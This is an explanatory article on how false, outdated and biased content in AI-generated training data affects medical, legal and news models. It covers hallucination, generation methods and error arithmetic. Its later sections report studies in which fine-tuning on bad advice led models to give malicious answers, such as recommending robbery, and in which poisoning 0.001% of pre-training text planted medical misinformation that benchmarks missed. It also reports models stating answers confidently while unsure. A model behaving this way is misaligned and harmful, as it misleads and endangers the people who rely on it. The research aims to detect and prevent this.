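# False and Biased Content in AI-Generated Training Data for Medicine, Law and Journalism

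## Synthetic training data, and why its errors cost most in medicine, law and journalism

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of existing text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of that text. Developers now also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. Some of it is false or slanted, and these faults can pass into the new model and then into its answers. They are a nuisance in any field, but they are worse when the answer is a drug dose, a filing deadline or a quotation from a named person.

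### How a model learns from text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a series of stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model. A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. After weeks or months, the developers have a base model with a general command of language and much information about the world. Post-training then adapts the base model to particular uses. One form of post-training is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised data set, such as a collection of clinical notes.

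Training a language model doesn't require anyone to mark the text as right or wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, treats every document as a data set in which each token is the label for the tokens before it. A false sentence therefore adjusts the model's weights in the same way as a true one.

Fine-tuning can also work with very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples through distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. Fifty bad examples would make up 5% of a set that size.

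### What synthetic data is, and why builders use it

Synthetic data means training examples that a model wrote, as opposed to records of people or events. An example might be a clinical note, a legal question with its answer, or a news article with a summary. The model that writes the examples is the generator, and the model that learns from them is the trained model.

Training corpora can contain enormous amounts of synthetic data. *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for a family of models, four of which trained on 22 trillion tokens in all. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic training corpus, which its builders expanded from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Some data falls between synthetic and natural. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), on a model from Yandex, uses the term "semi-synthetic" for web pages that a model has augmented and solutions that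 it has corrected. The corpus's natural sources include news, legal codes and clinical guidelines.

Developers of medical models tend to give privacy as their first reason for using synthetic data. Models memorise parts of their training text, so one trained on real notes may later reproduce a patient's details. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) avoids this by training only on synthetic notes, but warns that such data does not replace validation on real records. Privacy may matter less in practice, however, than the introductions to papers suggest. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, sorted 59 biomedical studies by purpose. Their table lists four studies that made synthetic data mainly to protect privacy, 15 that used it to supplement real data, and 40 that used it alone for training. Most of the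 datasets held fewer than 10,000 examples. The developers' main problem was a shortage of data, although privacy rules are one cause of that shortage.

Labels are scarce too. A label is the right answer attached to an example, such as how urgent a patient's message is, and in medicine it usually takes a clinician to supply one. With a generator, the builder can instead choose the urgency first and have the generator write a message to match. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) say that the source sets the facts and the generator only puts them into words. That is true when the generator follows the source, but the known risks listed in their survey include simulated patients and clinicians who contradict the facts of the case.

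Language models can also annotate data more cheaply than people. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reports that a domain expert took nearly six months to annotate 300 biomedical abstracts, while a pipeline of language models annotated more than 90,000 for under $150. At the expert's pace, 90,000 abstracts would take about 150 years. The savings depend heavily on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost per example of a quarter of a cent for a self-hosted model and about 36 cents for a leading commercial one, compared with 41 pence for labels from three crowdworkers.

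Developers of legal and news AI share the last two problems, but the first affects them much less because most court judgments and news articles are already public.

### Hallucination, omission and bias

A fine-tuning set might contain items like the three below. The first two are invented for illustration, and the third comes from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025).

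- A clinical note: "72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, takes warfarin. Three days of burning on urination, no fever. Dipstick positive for nitrites. Start co-trimoxazole, review in one week."
- A legal question, how long someone hurt by a careless driver in Florida has to sue, with the answer "Four years from the date of the crash."
- A news article with its summary. The article reports that a company's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The summary has the company beating expectations, and its chief executive praising a strong performance.

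All three read smoothly and all three are faulty.

The news summary is a hallucination, meaning fluent model output that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. A checker can find the error by comparing the summary with the article alone. The legal answer is also a hallucination, but it came with no source, so a checker has to compare it with the law itself. Florida's legislature cut the time limit for suing over a crash from four years to two in March 2023, and someone who relies on the old limit for a later crash can lose the right to sue.

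Whether a statement is true and whether its source supports it are separate questions. Liu and colleagues describe a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer is true but contradicts the passage. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe an answer about *Pride and Prejudice* that adds a completion date for the manuscript. The date may well be right, but it isn't in the source. A summary can also follow its article faithfully and still be false because the article is wrong.

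Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues count a claim only if it is false according to the evaluator's chosen reference, and they would mark an uncheckable claim "unknown". Alansari and Luqman also count unsupported claims. The wider definition suits someone building a data set, because they can't tell an unsupported truth from an unsupported falsehood without further checking. Under either definition, a builder who reports fewer hallucinations has to say which one produced the count.

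The clinical note omits important information, though it contains no false statement. It orders no clotting test, even though co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, strengthens the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. It also doesn't mention allergies. A reviewer who checked the note sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong. Apartsin and Aperstein observe that hospitals gave shift handovers a fixed structure because omissions at transfer are a leading source of harm. They also point out that real clinical messages are full of gaps, and that deliberately degraded text can make a model more robust. A missing allergy status is therefore useful when training a model to spot missing information, but harmful when training one to write notes.

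Bias is a skew across many examples, so it can't be found by checking them one at a time. *K2-Horizon* describes a harmless case. When the builders had a model write programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!" The phrase is fine in one exercise but a defect when repeated across a set of 259 million, so the builders removed it. Similarly, if every heart attack in a set of synthetic notes happened to a sixty-year-old man with crushing chest pain, each note could be medically accurate, but the set would still misrepresent who has heart attacks. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes this narrowing as a general tendency in synthetic text, which converges on the most common patterns and loses variance that natural text has. Over repeated generations of training, this can end in model collapse, a progressive loss of variety and accuracy.

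### Why errors cost more in these fields

*K2-Horizon* makes a reasonable case for not worrying much about errors in synthetic data. The team left most of its synthetic text unverified, neither comparing mathematical solutions with reference answers nor running the generated code. The paper argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, that its few bad tokens are ordinary label noise, and that strict filtering would discard the good tokens with the bad and make the data less varied. The team did remove text in which many tokens were corrupt at once, such as truncated generations and endless loops. Its largest model scored 92.5% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition exam, before post-training.

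The argument fits long mathematical working far better than it fits the Florida answer, where the wrong token, "four", is the entire content. Much the same is true of a dose or a speaker's name. Noise that averages out over trillions of tokens also may not average out over the few thousand examples in a typical medical dataset. Mathematical models can be corrected in post-training, when a program checks their answers and rewards the correct ones, but such a program seldom exists for diagnoses.

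People who ask medical questions often act on answers they cannot check. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll of 1,343 American adults, found that 32% had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those who asked about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a professional, and of those who asked about mental health, 58% did not. About a fifth of users gave the cost of seeing someone as a major reason for asking a chatbot. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Skipping the doctor does not always lead to harm, and many of the questions must have been trivial. An earlier and much smaller survey, Yun and Bickmore's *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), found that only 12 of 63 chatbot users cross-checked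 what they read, but also that only 30 followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines or social media.

The point is weaker for law, at least in court, where the opposing lawyer and the judge have reason to check citations. Someone handling a claim without a lawyer has no such protection. Newspaper readers can rarely verify a quotation, but a false one does little harm to each reader, and much of the damage falls on the person misquoted.

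Accurate citation matters most in law and news, where a statement's force often comes from whoever made it. A holding binds because a particular court issued it, and a quotation is worth printing because that person said those words. If the attribution is false, the statement may be worthless. In medicine, a correct dose is still correct if its footnote is wrong, but clinicians learn what works from a literature that relies on references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports on an audit that found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. That share is tiny, but the proportion of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, is among the sources of the *K2-Horizon* corpus, so fabricated references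 can also reach a model through its natural data.

Truth in these fields also depends on time and place. The four-year deadline to sue applied to a Florida crash in February 2023 but not to one that April, and it never applied in New York, which allows three years. News goes out of date even faster. In medicine, guidelines change and drug approvals differ between countries, but most of anatomy stays the same. A synthetic item that omits the date or jurisdiction can make a true statement false, even if it changes nothing else.

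Synthetic data can supply rare cases, but it can also leave them out. These cases matter most in medicine, where the unusual diagnosis is often the dangerous one to miss. Apartsin and Aperstein see an advantage in generators because a builder can request rare presentations instead of waiting for them to occur. There is some evidence that this works. Rao and colleagues cite a method called FairPlay, which generated extra records for under-represented patients and raised F1, a standard accuracy score, by up to 21% in predicting deaths. Those records were tables of patient data, though, and prose may be harder to generate well. A practitioners' guide, hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025), warns that models often miss the quirks of legal filings and medical records, and that critical edge cases go missing without real examples. The guide is based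 on experience and reports no measurements. Rare cases probably matter in law too, because disputes with an obvious answer tend to settle before a court writes anything down.

The cost of expert checking may be the most awkward of these conditions, because it is also why builders turned to synthetic data. A builder who could not afford a specialist to annotate 90,000 abstracts cannot afford one to review 90,000 machine annotations either, unless reviewing is much quicker than annotating. Research has not made up for the lack of checking. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that most work concentrates on generating data and pays limited attention to its quality. The expense differs by field. In medicine, a clinician's judgement is expensive at every stage. In law, a database search can confirm in a minute that a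 case exists, but it takes a lawyer to confirm that the case stands for the stated proposition. In journalism, verifying a quotation requires no degree, only a recording or a telephone call, though sometimes neither is possible.

Each of these conditions also occurs in other fields. Finance relies heavily on official filings and has facts that go out of date daily, and the faulty news summary above is as much a finance story as a news one. Tax advice changes with the date and the jurisdiction, as the Florida deadline does, and hamel.dev lists emergency response with medicine and law as a field where errors have serious consequences. None of these works measures how much harm a wrong training example does in each field, so ranking medicine, law and journalism highest is a judgement based on how many of the conditions each one combines. Finance has at least one advantage over these three fields,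 because a program can check every revenue figure in the set against the company's own filing at almost no cost.

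## How false content enters: the choice of generation method

The generation method determines whether a synthetic example can be checked against a source document, such as a company filing. Published research offers limited help in choosing a method. Zhang and colleagues find that most evaluations of generated data measure only how well the trained model performs on a later task. The model's average score can rise even if a few hundred wrong doses remain in the training data.

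### The main methods

The cheapest method is closed-book generation, in which the generator writes from memory with no source text supplied. A builder might ask it for 10,000 questions about drug interactions, with answers. This takes no documents and can cover any topic the builder can name, but the questions and answers come from the same memory. A generator that has learned an outdated Florida deadline will write a sensible question about the deadline and then answer it wrongly, and nothing in the pair will reveal the mistake. Asking the same generator to check its answers is only limited help, because it relies on the same memory. Someone has to find an outside source for each answer, and that work offsets much of the savings.

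In grounded generation, the builder gives the generator a source text to write from, such as a guideline or a judgment, and can then compare the output with it. In their survey, Alansari and Luqman call a contradiction of the source an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one. They also rate question answering from several sources as highly prone to hallucination, because the sources may conflict. A builder can avoid such conflicts by supplying one document at a time, but then can't include questions that require comparing documents, such as whether a later ruling narrowed an earlier one.

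Paraphrase and translation stay closest to real text, and a builder can use them to multiply a few thousand good documents. But they are riskier than they look. Alansari and Luqman report that summaries that rewrite their source contain more hallucinations than summaries that copy whole sentences from it, and a paraphrase rewrites everything. Often the error is a change to a single word or two, as when "may reduce the risk" becomes "reduces the risk", or "the court may order" becomes "the court must order". Rewording a sentence inside quotation marks produces a false quotation. Translation can produce a grammatical sentence with a different meaning, especially from ambiguous text or in languages with little training data. Builders will also struggle to find bilingual reviewers for those languages.

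When a model writes a case to fit a given label, such as a patient message to match a chosen level of urgency, the builder wants it to invent details, so a fictional patient's age cannot be false. The medicine can still be false, though, and the text may not fit its label. A message requested as urgent may describe a problem that could safely wait. A message can also make its urgency too obvious, in words that no real patient would use. This fault is harder to notice, and a model trained on such messages learns to look for those words. A builder who has real messages can instead ask a model to label them. The symptoms are then real, although the labels may still be wrong. Alansari and Luqman note that models hallucinate less often when they choose from a fixed list of options than when they write freely.

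Builders also copy a stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the trained model learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. They usually check the final answer against a known one and discard solutions that don't match. The *K2-Horizon* team defended keeping solutions with valid steps and a wrong answer. Filtering by answer also lets through wrong steps that happen to lead to the right answer. For example, a solution might correctly state that someone hurt in a 2024 Florida crash has two years to sue, but give the wrong reason, that Florida treats crashes as medical malpractice, which also has a two-year limit. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for a crash in February 2023.

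Filtering solutions by their final answers can let through bad reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess is much more likely than on open-ended ones. If a generator reasons soundly on 80% of four-option exam questions and in effect guesses at random on the rest, it will get 5% of all questions right by luck. The filter will keep 85% of the solutions, and one in 17 of those will rest on bad reasoning. Many builders sample several solutions to each question and keep any that reach the correct answer. With eight random guesses at a question the generator cannot solve, the chance of at least one correct answer is 90%, so the hardest questions could enter the training set with the worst reasoning.

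### Why generators invent details

A language model produces text by choosing likely next tokens. After the words "she takes metoprolol", a dose is likely, and 50 mg is a common dose, so the model may well add it to a clinical note whether or not the source mentions it. Nothing in this process tracks whether a dose came from the source or is just typical.

Models also recall rare facts less reliably. Training text may mention a common painkiller's dose many thousands of times and an orphan drug's dose in only a handful of places. When a model has learned a specific fact poorly, it tends to substitute a more common pattern. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes earlier research in which models prompted in Arabic supplied ravioli and whiskey where Arab food and drink would have fitted.

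Models can also make errors when they have the relevant knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They asked models which scientist each biography described, and separately asked about the individual facts. In many cases a model chose the wrong scientist even though it had answered the questions about the facts correctly. In their example, a model asked whether a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity is Einstein or Fermi may still choose Einstein, because Einstein and relativity appear together so often in training text.

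They also give a mathematical account of this. In simplified form:

odds of the wrong answer against the right one ≳ (frequency of the wrong association ÷ frequency of the right one) × (confidence of the wrong association in its answer ÷ confidence of the right one in its answer)

If the wrong association is 50 times as common and the two confidences are equal, the odds are roughly 50 to 1 in favour of the error. The derivation assumes that the wording of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates. This is a strong assumption when the prompt contains the deciding fact, and Hu and colleagues accept that it can fail when the two candidates have often appeared together in training. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

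The result matters for anyone who wants to generate unusual cases. A request for a heart attack without chest pain, for example, goes against one of the strongest associations in medical text. The tests by Hu and colleagues covered scientists and everyday decisions, so applying their finding to clinical notes is a guess. The builder can easily check it by counting how many of the generated notes mention chest pain anyway.

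Training can reward guessing too. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right raises its expected score by guessing. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing helps only when the chance is above 50%. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic also found a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5, another of its 2026 models, stated an answer confidently while unsure of it, so confident wording is a poor reason to keep an example.

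The last cause is the one builders control most directly. If a template requires an age, a weight, an allergy and a dose, the generator will fill in all four, even when the source gives only two. Lamba and colleagues cite an old case in which GPT-3, given incomplete clinical prompts, made up fluent prescriptions. A prompt can also contain a false assumption, for instance by asking for a summary of a ruling that no court issued. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had an honesty rate of 80% on a test of false premises, higher than the two earlier models named in the digest. The simplest remedy is to let the generator write "not stated" and check that it sometimes does.

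### How often current models get facts wrong

Published error rates for the best models range from under 1% to over 35%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the test questions and in what counts as an error.

The highest error rates come from hard questions answered without web search. On the 2,925 questions about scientists, Hu and colleagues measured error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. They designed the questions to mislead, so these rates overstate what a builder would see on ordinary questions. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Those questions test whether a model notices a constraint and require little factual memory.

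*Honesty & Hallucinations* also gives results on ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge. Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly, the lowest share among the models compared, and about a third correctly. It was "unsure" on the other 55.2%. If a builder discarded the unsure responses and kept the rest, about 27% of the answers in the data set would be wrong, compared with 12.1% of all responses.

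Error rates are much lower on tests that allow web search and count individual claims in long answers. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for five of its 2025 models, shows that between 0.6% and 5.7% of claims were wrong on two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. On prompts from real ChatGPT use, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims were wrong for GPT-5's reasoning version, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. Search can't be credited with the whole gap between these figures and the closed-book ones, because the questions also differ.

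The same model can get very different scores on similar tests. AIgazine reports a later OpenAI evaluation, also on prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT conversations, in which GPT-5 Thinking's rate of incorrect claims was 1.1%, about a quarter of its earlier figure. The newer GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 0.8%. Yet the share of GPT-5 Thinking's responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. Different prompts or a different model judge (the language model that grades the answers) could produce such a shift even if the model under test stayed the same.

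The published numbers are less useful for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI warns against treating the absolute rates as typical, since it chose conversations in which models had already failed.

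The number more likely to circulate is 4.2%, Astra's score on an "internal hallucination benchmark" in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Sol scored 12.2%. These scores probably aren't rates of false facts, because OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment and the accompanying text describes a threefold fall in inaccurate statements about the model's own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed Astra's score from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day of the launch. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. The score is not a suitable basis for estimating how many synthetic drug questions will be wrong. To estimate that, the builder has to run the chosen generator on the actual prompts and check a sample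 of the output.

### Errors that come from the source

A generator that follows its source perfectly will also copy the source's mistakes. An answer written today from a law firm's 2022 page on Florida crashes will repeat the old four-year deadline for filing suit. A claim checker, a model or program that decides whether a source supports a statement, will pass the answer because the page supports it.

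Retracted research causes the same problem. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 Covid-19 patients that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. Three of its authors retracted it within two weeks, after outside reviewers could not obtain the data. Copies downloaded before the retraction do not mention it.

The source may be synthetic too. If a model wrote the news story or patient record that a builder takes as real, the claim checker will compare the new text against details the model invented. People also plant false pages on purpose. Comparing two sources helps only if they are independent, because an encyclopedia entry that relies on a model-written article will agree with it whether or not the article is true.

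Generation from a small number of sources multiplies these errors. If a builder makes 40 examples from each document, one false sentence near the top of a document could turn up in most of them. Removing duplicates won't catch it, because the wording differs each time. The builder needs provenance, a record of where each example came from and how it was changed, to find everything made from a source that turns out to be bad.

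### From wrong claims to faulty documents

An error rate of 2% sounds tolerable until one asks how many documents it affects. The rate refers to atomic claims, single statements that a reader can judge true or false by themselves. A document is free of errors only if all of its claims are right. Suppose each document holds 20 claims and each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others:

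chance of no error = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.67 ≈ 0.33

About 33% of the documents with 20 claims contain an error. The share is 18% with 10 claims per document and 64% with 50. To make 95% of the 20-claim documents error-free, the builder would need to reduce the error rate to about one wrong claim in 390.

Real errors are seldom independent. A generator that mistakes the drug will probably also get the dose and side effects wrong. For a given number of wrong claims, this clustering means that fewer documents contain errors. In 1,000 documents with 20 claims each, a 2% error rate means 400 wrong claims. If each faulty document contains one wrong claim, 400 documents (40%) are faulty. If each contains four, 100 (10%) are faulty, and if all 20 claims are wrong, only 20 (2%) are. The same 2% error rate among claims can therefore mean that anywhere from 2% to 40%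 of documents are faulty.

Errors can also cluster by topic. If nine-tenths of the documents cover familiar subjects, with 0.5% of claims wrong, and one-tenth cover rare diseases, with 15.5% wrong, the average is still 2%. About 18% of all documents now contain an error, and more than half of those are about rare diseases. Almost every rare-disease document contains an error, so a builder would do better to check those documents first than to spread the same effort evenly.

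OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT traffic give a rough idea of how far errors in real output depart from independence. GPT-5's reasoning version averaged 7.2 correct claims per response and got 4.5% of its claims wrong, which implies about 7.5 claims per response. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one, but OpenAI counted a major error in only 4.8%. For o3, the same calculation gives about 70%, while OpenAI counted 22%. Part of the difference must be minor errors, which OpenAI's response figure leaves out, and some of the rest may be due to errors clustering in the same responses. Counting faulty documents directly is therefore a better way to measure their share than calculating it from the error rate per claim.

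The table sets out the error to expect from each method and the check to budget for when choosing it.

| Method | Typical error | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions and answers | A false or outdated fact that sounds right | Look up each claim in an outside source |
| Grounded generation from a document | A contradiction, an unsupported addition, or an error copied from the source | Compare each claim with the source, then check the source's date, status and origin |
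| Paraphrase | A lost qualifier, or a changed name, number or quotation | Compare sentence by sentence, with exact matching for figures and quoted words |
| Translation | A fluent sentence with a different meaning | Have a bilingual reader compare the two texts |
| Case written to fit a label | Text that doesn't deserve its label, or gives it away; impossible medicine or law | Have someone label the text without seeing the intended label, and have an expert read a sample |
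| Copied step-by-step reasoning | A right answer that rests on wrong steps | Check the steps as well as the answer, and prefer open-ended questions |

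## What wrong training examples do to the finished model

Checking every claim in a data set is expensive, so a builder has to decide how many errors to leave in. Published estimates of how much wrong data it takes to damage a model range from 0.001% of the text to more than half of the examples. The estimates vary so widely because researchers put the errors into different stages of training and looked for different kinds of damage. Some counted dangerous advice, some looked for malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and some tested whether the model repeated a specific false fact.

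### Wrong answers in a fine-tuning set

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of wrong answers in training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, on sets of 6,000 questions and answers about health, law, finance or code. The share of correct answers ranged from 10% to 90% across the sets. The errors were either obvious or subtle, except in code, where all were obvious. Each fine-tuned model then answered up to 100 new questions from its field, and a model judge graded the answers on five levels from "excellent" to "dangerous". The table gives the percentage of graded answers that were dangerous, calculated from the team's counts.

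| Wrong answers in training set | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors | Health, obvious errors | Health, subtle errors | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 76% | 73% | 78% | 73% | 65% |
| 75% | 37% | 9% | 52% | 20% | 52% | 6% |
| 50% | 6% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

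The damage grows much faster than the share of wrong training answers. When half of the legal training answers were obviously wrong, 6 of 100 test answers were dangerous, but the number rose to 37 at 75% wrong and 87 at 90%. One likely reason for the low number at 50% is that GPT-4o could already answer such questions, and the correct half of the training set reinforced this ability. Before fine-tuning, all of its legal and health answers were good or excellent.

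The test method may also hide some of the damage. The team ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. A model with a moderate tendency towards bad advice could show almost none of it at that setting, but more at the settings chatbots normally use. The samples were also too small for a zero in the table to rule out dangerous answers. If none of 100 answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. For the subtle errors in health and finance, the judge graded only about 50 answers per model, so the true rate behind a zero could be nearly 6%.

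The paper contradicts itself about small amounts of wrong data. Its abstract says that 10–25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance in the field, while its results section calls the effect of the same amounts insignificant. The tables clearly support the results section on dangerous answers, but the counts of top-graded answers give the abstract more support. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave 78 excellent legal answers out of 100, and the model whose training set had 10% obvious errors gave only 9. But the model with 75% obvious errors still gave 5, so the errors can hardly explain most of the fall. Fine-tuning itself probably changed the style of the answers. A model fine-tuned on entirely correct answers would have shown how much of the fall came from fine-tuning alone, but the point that the paper plots as "100% correct" is GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

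Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data and so benefits from warnings about bad data. That is a reason to rely on the tables more than on the abstract, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

Subtle errors did less damage than obvious ones at most levels, according to the model judge. It is hard to know how far to trust this result, because a model judge could easily miss an answer that is out of date. One legal model trained on subtle errors, for example, answered that an American patent goes to whoever invented first. Like the old Florida deadline, that rule was once correct, but the United States dropped it in 2013.

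### Emergent misalignment

Wrong examples can also change how a model behaves on subjects the training set never mentions. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples with security holes and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on examples that are wrong in one narrow area.

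In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in eight subjects, including health and law. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

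To find out how many bad examples this takes, the team mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test and found a higher threshold in finance. When 50% of the training answers were subtly wrong, none of the model's answers were malicious, but 5% were at 75% and 39% were at 90%. They found no misalignment in code. Their health results can't be compared, because the published table repeats the finance figures row for row, apparently by mistake. The 25% figure therefore comes from one data set and one test, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating it as a lower bound.

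Their explanation is that a model pre-trained on the web can imitate many kinds of writer, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to write like those characters, because they would have given the answers in the fine-tuning data. They would also recommend a robbery, so the model becomes more likely to do that too.

There is fairly strong evidence that a specific feature of a model's internal activity helps control misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates this activity into features that people can often interpret. Of the 2.1 million features, the one with the most control over misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the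 misaligned models made such answers rarer.

The same feature also became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model showed no misalignment on the 44 test prompts at that level. A company that can inspect its model's internal activity could use this increase as an early warning. A hospital or publisher that fine-tunes a commercial model through the developer's service usually can't. The increase shows that the model has begun to change in a way that leads to harm when more of the examples are bad, but it doesn't show that a training set with 5% bad examples is harmful.

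The main weakness of these experiments as evidence about ordinary hallucinations is that the team asked the generator for wrong answers. The obviously wrong ones were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. A generator that gets a filing deadline wrong makes a mistake that a careful lawyer could also make. If the explanation about characters is right, honest mistakes should cause less misalignment than reckless advice, but these experiments don't compare the two.

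Misalignment also took little training to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps of four correct examples each, or 140 examples, though the paper reports 120. Malicious answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A small amount of correct data from another field may therefore remove the malice but leave the original errors, such as wrong doses in a medical model, in place.

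A builder might hope to prevent the problem by finding and deleting the worst examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tried this with OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. After training on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The team then estimated how much each example had contributed:

influence of an example ≈ −(gradient of the bad behaviour) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss)

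A gradient is the direction of change in the model's weights that increases some quantity fastest. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the example, and training moves the weights to reduce it. H describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, which determines how far the weights move in each direction. An example has high influence if learning it also moves the weights towards the bad behaviour.

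Deleting a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Deleting the 20% with the most influence lowered it only to about 40%, and deleting the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. The examples evidently differed in their effect, but removing a small group of them would not have fixed the model. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. Those 295 examples included no correct advice, so this result doesn't mean that a set with 5% bad advice would do the same.

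The rankings also transferred poorly between models. In the career and education sets, the examples with the most influence on one model sometimes had the least on another. Knowing an example's influence may therefore matter less in practice than knowing whether its advice is good or bad. An ordinary safety classifier called WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly on a set with equal amounts of each. But reckless advice is easier to recognise than an outdated deadline, so WildGuard may do less well on the subtle errors that worry builders most.

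### Misinformation in pre-training

Much smaller amounts of false text can do harm in pre-training. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training corpus, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, but they matched uncorrupted models on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use to test medical models.

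Wrong training examples led to a modest rise in harmful completions. The review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi et al., 2025) puts the rise at 4.8%.

The dose was 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000. That percentage is not meaningful for a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples, where it would be less than a tenth of one example. Even in pre-training, it makes the dose look smaller than it was. The false text concerned chosen medical topics, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place. If text about one of those topics makes up 0.01% of a corpus, misinformation about it that fills 0.001% of the corpus is a tenth of the text on that topic. By the same reasoning, rare diseases are more exposed than common ones, because a few false documents make up a larger share of the text about them.

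This may also explain why the benchmarks showed no effect. They cover medicine broadly, so errors confined to a few topics would change few answers.

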